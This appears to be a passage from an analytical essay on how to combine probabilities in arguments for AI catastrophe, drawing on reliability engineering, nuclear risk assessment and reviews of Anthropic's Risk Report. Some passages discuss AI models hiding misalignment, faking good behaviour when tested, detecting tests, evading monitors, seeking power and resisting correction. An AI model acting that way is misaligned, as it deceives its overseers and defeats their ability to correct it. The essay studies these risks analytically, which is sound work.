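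The four stories may not cover every way to survive. Besides scientific barriers and bans, other events could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful: investors might run out of money, or a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. If AI does become extremely powerful, rival systems might prevent each other from taking over, even if their goals are dangerous and people fail to detect them.

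Cappelen and colleagues call their four stories the main paths to survival, so the reply affects the size of their estimate more than their method. If each story has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability that all four fail is 6.25%. A fifth route with a one-in-five chance of working after the other four have failed would lower the probability of doom to 5%. That chance must also be conditional, because the fifth route may be less likely to work in a world where the other four have failed.

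### A condition that several reassurances share

AI developers now publish layered arguments about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

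In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

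Several reasons for thinking an AI model is safe can depend on its limited capability. A model that is bad at long, complicated plans can do less damage, is more likely to make a mistake that a monitor notices, and is less able to fake good behaviour in a test. All three protections could be weaker for a much more capable model, even with the same monitor and test.

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model's capabilities are limited. If the evaluator is right, each of the three protections has a 1% chance of failing, and if the evaluator is wrong, each has a 50% chance. In either case, the protections fail independently of one another. Each protection then has a 5.9% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three gives about 0.02%. The correct probability that all three fail is 1.25%, about 60 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the evaluator is wrong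 about the model's capabilities.

For any one model, this dependence is between beliefs, because the model's capabilities are fixed but the evaluator doesn't know them exactly. Better tests could reduce it, unless the model hides what it can do. Over a series of increasingly capable models, the same dependence could show up in a record of failures, because all three protections would tend to fail on the later models. The rise in capability that would cause this may already have begun. In November, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, with much more access to internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

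## Which reliability lessons carry over to AI risk premises and which do not

Some lessons that engineers and lenders have learned from dependent failures follow from the rules of probability, so they apply to any events or claims, including premises about AI. Others apply only when there are many failures to count, or when the probabilities are very small.

### Multiplying unconditional probabilities

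The most basic lesson, never to multiply the unconditional probabilities of linked events, carries over completely because the chain rule holds for credences as well as for failure rates. In the hard-or-easy example, multiplying your three unconditional credences of 0.45 gives 9%, but your credence that all three premises are true should be 26%.

Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional, so his formula allows for dependence between premises. But his numbers may still reflect too little updating on the earlier premises. Carlsmith accepts this, but points out that a possible bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Someone who guesses the probability of catastrophe directly has to allow for the same links between premises, without writing any of them down.

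Engineers and lenders usually expect that ignoring dependence will make joint failure look too rare, because valves that share a technician and borrowers who share an economy tend to fail together. But Ferson and colleagues describe a pair of safety systems in which one always starts first and wears out faster, which could make the two less likely to fail together than if they were independent. This part of the lesson needs changing for AI risk arguments, where such exceptions may be more common because a serious accident may prompt correction. A critic who finds that a forecaster ignored dependence therefore still has to work out whether the forecast is too low or too high.

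### Estimating dependence from past events

Nuclear engineers estimate how strongly failures depend on each other by counting how often one cause disables several components. This method does not carry over to AI risk premises. Measuring how premise 4 affects premise 5 this way would require many worlds in which people had built dangerous AI, so that you could compare how often humanity lost control in worlds with and without a trillion-dollar disaster.

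History offers partial substitutes. Researchers could count how often serious accidents with aircraft, drugs or reactors led governments to fix the underlying problem, and forecasters would be unwise to ignore the results. But they would still have to judge how similar those cases are to an AI system that resists correction, and two people who had seen the same counts could reasonably disagree about that.

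Engineers also handle some dependence in ways other than counting joint failures. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) distinguish lower-level dependence, which is between the events themselves, from upper-level dependence, which is between an analyst's uncertain estimates of their probabilities. They say that analysts generally assume there is no upper-level dependence, and that this can change the results as much as a wrong assumption about dependence between the events. Nuclear engineers are an exception, since they use one uncertain failure rate for all components whose rates come from the same data.

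The method of conditioning on a shared factor carries over from reliability analysis to AI risk premises. A forecaster can name an unknown that bears on several premises, estimate the probability of each premise for each value the unknown might have, and average the results. The estimates are still judgements, but other people can see and dispute each one.

### Adding protection or gathering evidence

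Engineers guard against failures with a shared cause by adding backups, preferably of a different kind. Suppose a developer in the hard-or-easy example adds a safeguard, so that a catastrophe requires all three premises to be true and the safeguard to fail. The table compares two safeguards, each with a 45% chance of failing overall.

| Safeguard added | Risk if alignment is hard | Risk if alignment is easy | Overall risk |
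|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 0.1% | 25.7% |
| One that fails 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy | 41.0% | 0.01% | 20.5% |
| One that fails 45% of the time either way | 23.0% | 0.05% | 11.5% |

The first safeguard lowers the risk by only a fifth, because it is least reliable when alignment is hard, which is when nearly all the danger arises. The second lowers the risk by more than half. So the lesson about diverse protection carries over, as long as "diverse" means that the safeguards rely on different assumptions. Physical limits on what an AI system can reach might resemble the second safeguard more than another round of similar training would.

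Adding safeguards does not make the assumptions behind them true. If developers wrongly assume that checking an AI system's work is much easier than doing it, every safeguard that relies on this assumption is weaker than they think, even if a different team built each one.

Resolving the shared unknown, by contrast, would remove the belief-based dependence. If you learned that alignment was hard, your credence that all three premises are true would rise from 26% to 51%, and if you learned that it was easy, your credence would fall to 0.1%. In either case, you could correctly multiply your updated probabilities for the three premises.

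But learning the answer has practical value only if somebody would act on it, because the average of the two possible results is still 26% beforehand. Suppose a long delay would remove the risk, and a government considers the delay as bad as a 15% chance of catastrophe. With no further evidence it should delay, because 15% is less than 26%. If it could first find out whether alignment is hard, it would delay only in that case and otherwise accept a risk of 0.1%. The average harm, counting the delay itself, would then be about half as large as if it delayed regardless.

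The evidence may also be hard to get or interpret. The National Academies warn that more information can increase uncertainty by revealing unrecognised sources of it. They also note that intelligence agencies often want at least two independent ways of confirming an event such as an attack, but that these may share an error if analysts don't fully understand the sources of uncertainty. Tests of AI systems could have the same problem. If a system can detect testing, passing a second test adds little evidence beyond the first.

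### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

An engineer who doesn't know how several failures depend on each other can calculate the range of answers that any dependence could produce. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Ferson and colleagues give these bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because the events cannot all happen more often than the rarest of them does. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one event does not happen cannot exceed the sum of each event's chance of not happening.

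In one example, three events have probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so the probability that all three happen is between zero and 0.001. That upper bound is enough for an engineer who only has to show that a joint failure will happen less than once in 500 demands, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate the dependence between the events.

For three premises at 45% each, the same formula gives a range from 0% to 45%, which includes both the 9% from assuming independence and the correct 26%. The formula still holds for premises, but it gives a forecaster with middling credences almost no help. It is more useful to someone who is confident about every premise. If six premises each have a probability of 95%, the probability that all six are true is at least 70%, however they depend on each other.

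Bounds can be uninformative in engineering too. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues apply them to a pressure tank with several relays and switches, which is required to have a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. The probability that the tank meets this requirement is between 0.969 and 1 if they assume independence, but between 0 and 1 if they assume nothing about dependence. The assessors of two-channel reactor software had a similar problem because their bound on the system's failure probability was no better than their doubt about one channel.

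Assuming positive dependence can narrow the range. For two events, it raises the lower bound from the general formula's value to the product of their probabilities. With three or more, the product is a valid lower bound if each event is at least as likely given all the earlier ones as it is on its own. Positive dependence or independence within each pair isn't enough, because three premises at 0.45 could be independent in pairs and still never all be true together. If those premises meet the full condition, the range becomes 9% to 45%, but a forecaster who expects accidents to prompt correction may be unwilling to assume that they do.

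Someone who thinks that alignment difficulty affects all three premises has a reason to reject most of the range from 0 to 0.45. Varying the strength of that effect is more informative than reporting the full range, and in the earlier examples with three premises at 0.45 it gave answers from 0.095 to 0.365. Any narrower range depends on a judgement about dependence that nobody can check, but the 0.45s are unchecked judgements too, so leaving out what one believes about dependence doesn't make the answer more honest.

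The upper bound also holds for conditional probabilities, because every factor in the chain rule is at most one and the product therefore cannot exceed the smallest factor. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 5% for premise 5, that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into total disempowerment, must give Carlsmith's conclusion at most 5%, whatever they think of the other premises. Two people who disagree about the conclusion may therefore learn more from discussing the lowest factor than from reviewing all six.

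### Floors under very small products

Some nuclear analysts reject very small probabilities obtained by multiplication. In an accident, reactor operators may have to take several actions, and analysts estimate the probability that they get all of them wrong. If there are three actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of error, and the errors are assumed to be independent, that probability is one in a billion.

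Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, discuss American guidance that suggests a minimum of about one in 100,000 for the combined probability, unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. The guidance sets this floor because analysts rarely model every event that could disrupt all the actions at once, such as an operator's heart attack. In the example, the floor would make the estimate 10,000 times as high. Later guidance sometimes lowers it to one in a million. Presley and colleagues say that neither number has a particular technical basis, although both match thresholds that people commonly use in decisions.

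They also describe the problems with applying a floor everywhere. Suppose two accident sequences each get the floor of one in 100,000 because the same operator might have a heart attack. Adding the sequences gives two in 100,000, which counts one heart attack twice. A floor also doesn't show what to fix, and it can give the same probability to a situation with two chances to recover and one with five, which hides the difference from the people who plan training.

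Presley and colleagues therefore recommend using the floor as a test. Analysts calculate the risk without it and then with it. If the decision stays the same, they can stop. If it changes, they examine the accident sequences responsible and describe in detail how the operators would respond and what could prevent that response.

Floors matter little for the main AI risk estimates, which are already far above them. Carlsmith's 5.1% is about 5,000 times the nuclear floor of one in 100,000, and even the superforecasters' product of 0.2% is 200 times that floor. The nuclear floor applies to trained operators following tested procedures, and there is no reason to expect the right floor for an AI argument to be the same.

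The test carries over better than the number, and it is most useful for claims of safety. If a developer says that ten safeguards will all fail together only once in 10 billion times, a reviewer should look for something that could disable all ten. The same test applies when a sceptic divides an AI catastrophe into so many stages that the product falls below one in a million. The test can't show that either estimate is wrong, but the effect of almost any overlooked dependence would be large compared with the estimate.

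### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a correctly calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for relaxing this assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but you think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000. Your estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a flaw.

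Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on it.

A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States shows how small chances of error add up in a long argument. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million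 times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. The study had relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The same correction has a much smaller effect on a probability of several percent. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw could raise Carlsmith's 5.1% by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Someone might reasonably think an argument about future AI is far more likely to be flawed than one about particle physics, and put the chance of a flaw at 20%. If they would estimate the risk at 1% without the argument, their total is 4.3%, and if they would estimate it at 20%, their total is 8.1%. These changes are worth making, but they are no larger than many disagreements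 over a single premise.

The direction of the correction is also less certain for AI risk arguments. Doubts about an argument that a risk is as low as one in a billion nearly always raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument for a very high risk lower the estimate. Carlsmith has doubts that would lower his own figure, because he thinks detailed visions of the future like his generally turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it. He says he tried to allow for this in his probabilities, though only hazily, so a reader who lowers his figure further for the same reasons may be counting them twice.

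A second, independent argument reduces the effect of a flaw in the first. Physicists gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. First, they expected any black holes to evaporate at once. Second, black holes that did not evaporate should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether charged black holes were dangerous. Third, if both of those arguments were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that a black hole would not consume the Earth quickly. The first two reasons rely on current theories of physics, so one mistake could undermine both, while the third uses observations of stars.

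Arguments can share causes of failure, just as valves do. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of that 1% comes from a theory both arguments share, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who offers several reasons why AI will be safe, or dangerous, should check whether those reasons all depend on the same belief about alignment.

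### No agreed reference class

Some critics think people should not assign probabilities to AI premises at all, in which case how to combine them hardly matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use frequencies from a reference class of similar past events, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. The third is to offer a personal judgement, which they consider a guess unless one of the other two supports it. They see no adequate reference class or theory for human extinction caused by AI.

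The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities between 0.25% and 12% for extinction from AI by 2100. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. A good track record wouldn't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the other score better.

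Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for reference classes anyway, comparing superhuman AI with the arrival of more capable species, known threats of human extinction, past inventions, defective products and several other classes. Depending on how these are combined, the starting probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. This range could support the critics, since each side can choose the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. For example, comparing AI with humans' effect on other animals gives a higher estimate than comparing it with asteroids and other known threats.

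The choice of reference class can be an unknown that several premises share. Someone who became convinced that AI resembles a new species rather than a new product would probably think it more likely both that AI systems will seek power and that people will fail to stop them. Disagreement about reference classes is therefore a reason to expect more dependence between beliefs in the premises.

Engineers also make decisions using probabilities that they cannot get by counting. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that AI differs from this case only in degree, and that people have to work with rough expert judgements whenever doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference in degree is large, because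 the Challenger engineers had seen damage on earlier flights to the same kind of seal that failed, while there is no earlier case of AI disempowering humanity.

Large pipe breaks in nuclear plants are a closer precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to know how often pipes of different sizes would break and let reactor coolant escape. The largest breaks are too rare to estimate from operating records, and models of crack growth were also inadequate. So twelve experts compared possible causes of a break with a few well-defined reference cases. For each comparison, they gave a middle value and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and they explained their reasons in day-long interviews.

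The panel judged dependence as well as frequency. Its members thought that the safety cultures of plant operators and their regulators were highly correlated, but that safety culture was independent of the physical ageing of pipes. Nobody had measured either relationship by counting. The NRC has general guidance on collecting expert judgements in this way, which it developed partly through three pilot applications.

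A software assessor's probability that a reactor's backup program is perfect is a credence in a single proposition, like Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3.

These precedents show that a responsible institution can use such probabilities, but not that the probabilities are accurate. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, report that the pipe experts agreed broadly about the technical issues but much less about the numbers. The group estimate depended most on how the researchers combined the individual estimates. Ordinary averages gave much higher results than geometric means, and the same choice made a big difference in Bates's survey of AI risk. For this reason, Tregoning and colleagues don't recommend one set of estimates for every use. Forecasters of AI catastrophe also have much less to base their judgements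 on than the pipe experts, who could use records of smaller leaks.

The reference-class objection is a strong reason not to base a policy on a figure such as 5% alone, but a weaker reason to stop using conditional probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not object to AI risk forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decision makers. Even a government that rejects every number still has to judge whether the safeguards it relies on would all fail for the same reason.

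### Does the distinction change any number?

Whether the dependence is frequency-based or belief-based doesn't matter to somebody who accepts all these probabilities and has to make a single decision today, with no time to gather evidence or change any safeguards. The answer to the hard-or-easy example is 26% in either case.

The distinction matters once that person can do something about the risk. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, give the three premises the same conditional probabilities of 0.45, 0.72 and 0.79, which multiply to 26%. Anna's numbers come from not knowing whether alignment is hard. Ben thinks he knows how hard it is, but expects each failure to cause the next, because the first dangerous system would damage the institutions that people need to stop it.

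Research on alignment difficulty could move Anna's estimate to 51% or 0.1%, but it would leave Ben's where it is. If a government set up an emergency team that no AI system could disrupt, the earlier failures would no longer make the third one more likely. The third probability in Ben's chain would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, and his total to about 15%. Anna's total would stay at 26%, because she never thought the earlier failures would weaken the response. She expects it to fail because alignment is probably hard if the first two premises are true, and protecting the team from disruption doesn't make alignment easier.

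The National Academies draw a similar contrast for nuclear attack warning systems. More research may help when a decision is difficult because of ignorance, but when it is difficult because a detector sometimes gives random false alarms, the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent one.

The distinction also changes the risk estimates for a series of AI systems. Suppose developers release five generations, and each has a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. If alignment is either hard for all five or easy for all five, and the generations are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49%. If alignment is instead hard or easy independently for each generation, the chance is 77%. In the first case, a safe first generation would lower the credence that alignment is hard from 50% to 33%, and the risk from the second generation from 26% to 17%. In the second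 case, the risk from the second generation would still be 26%.
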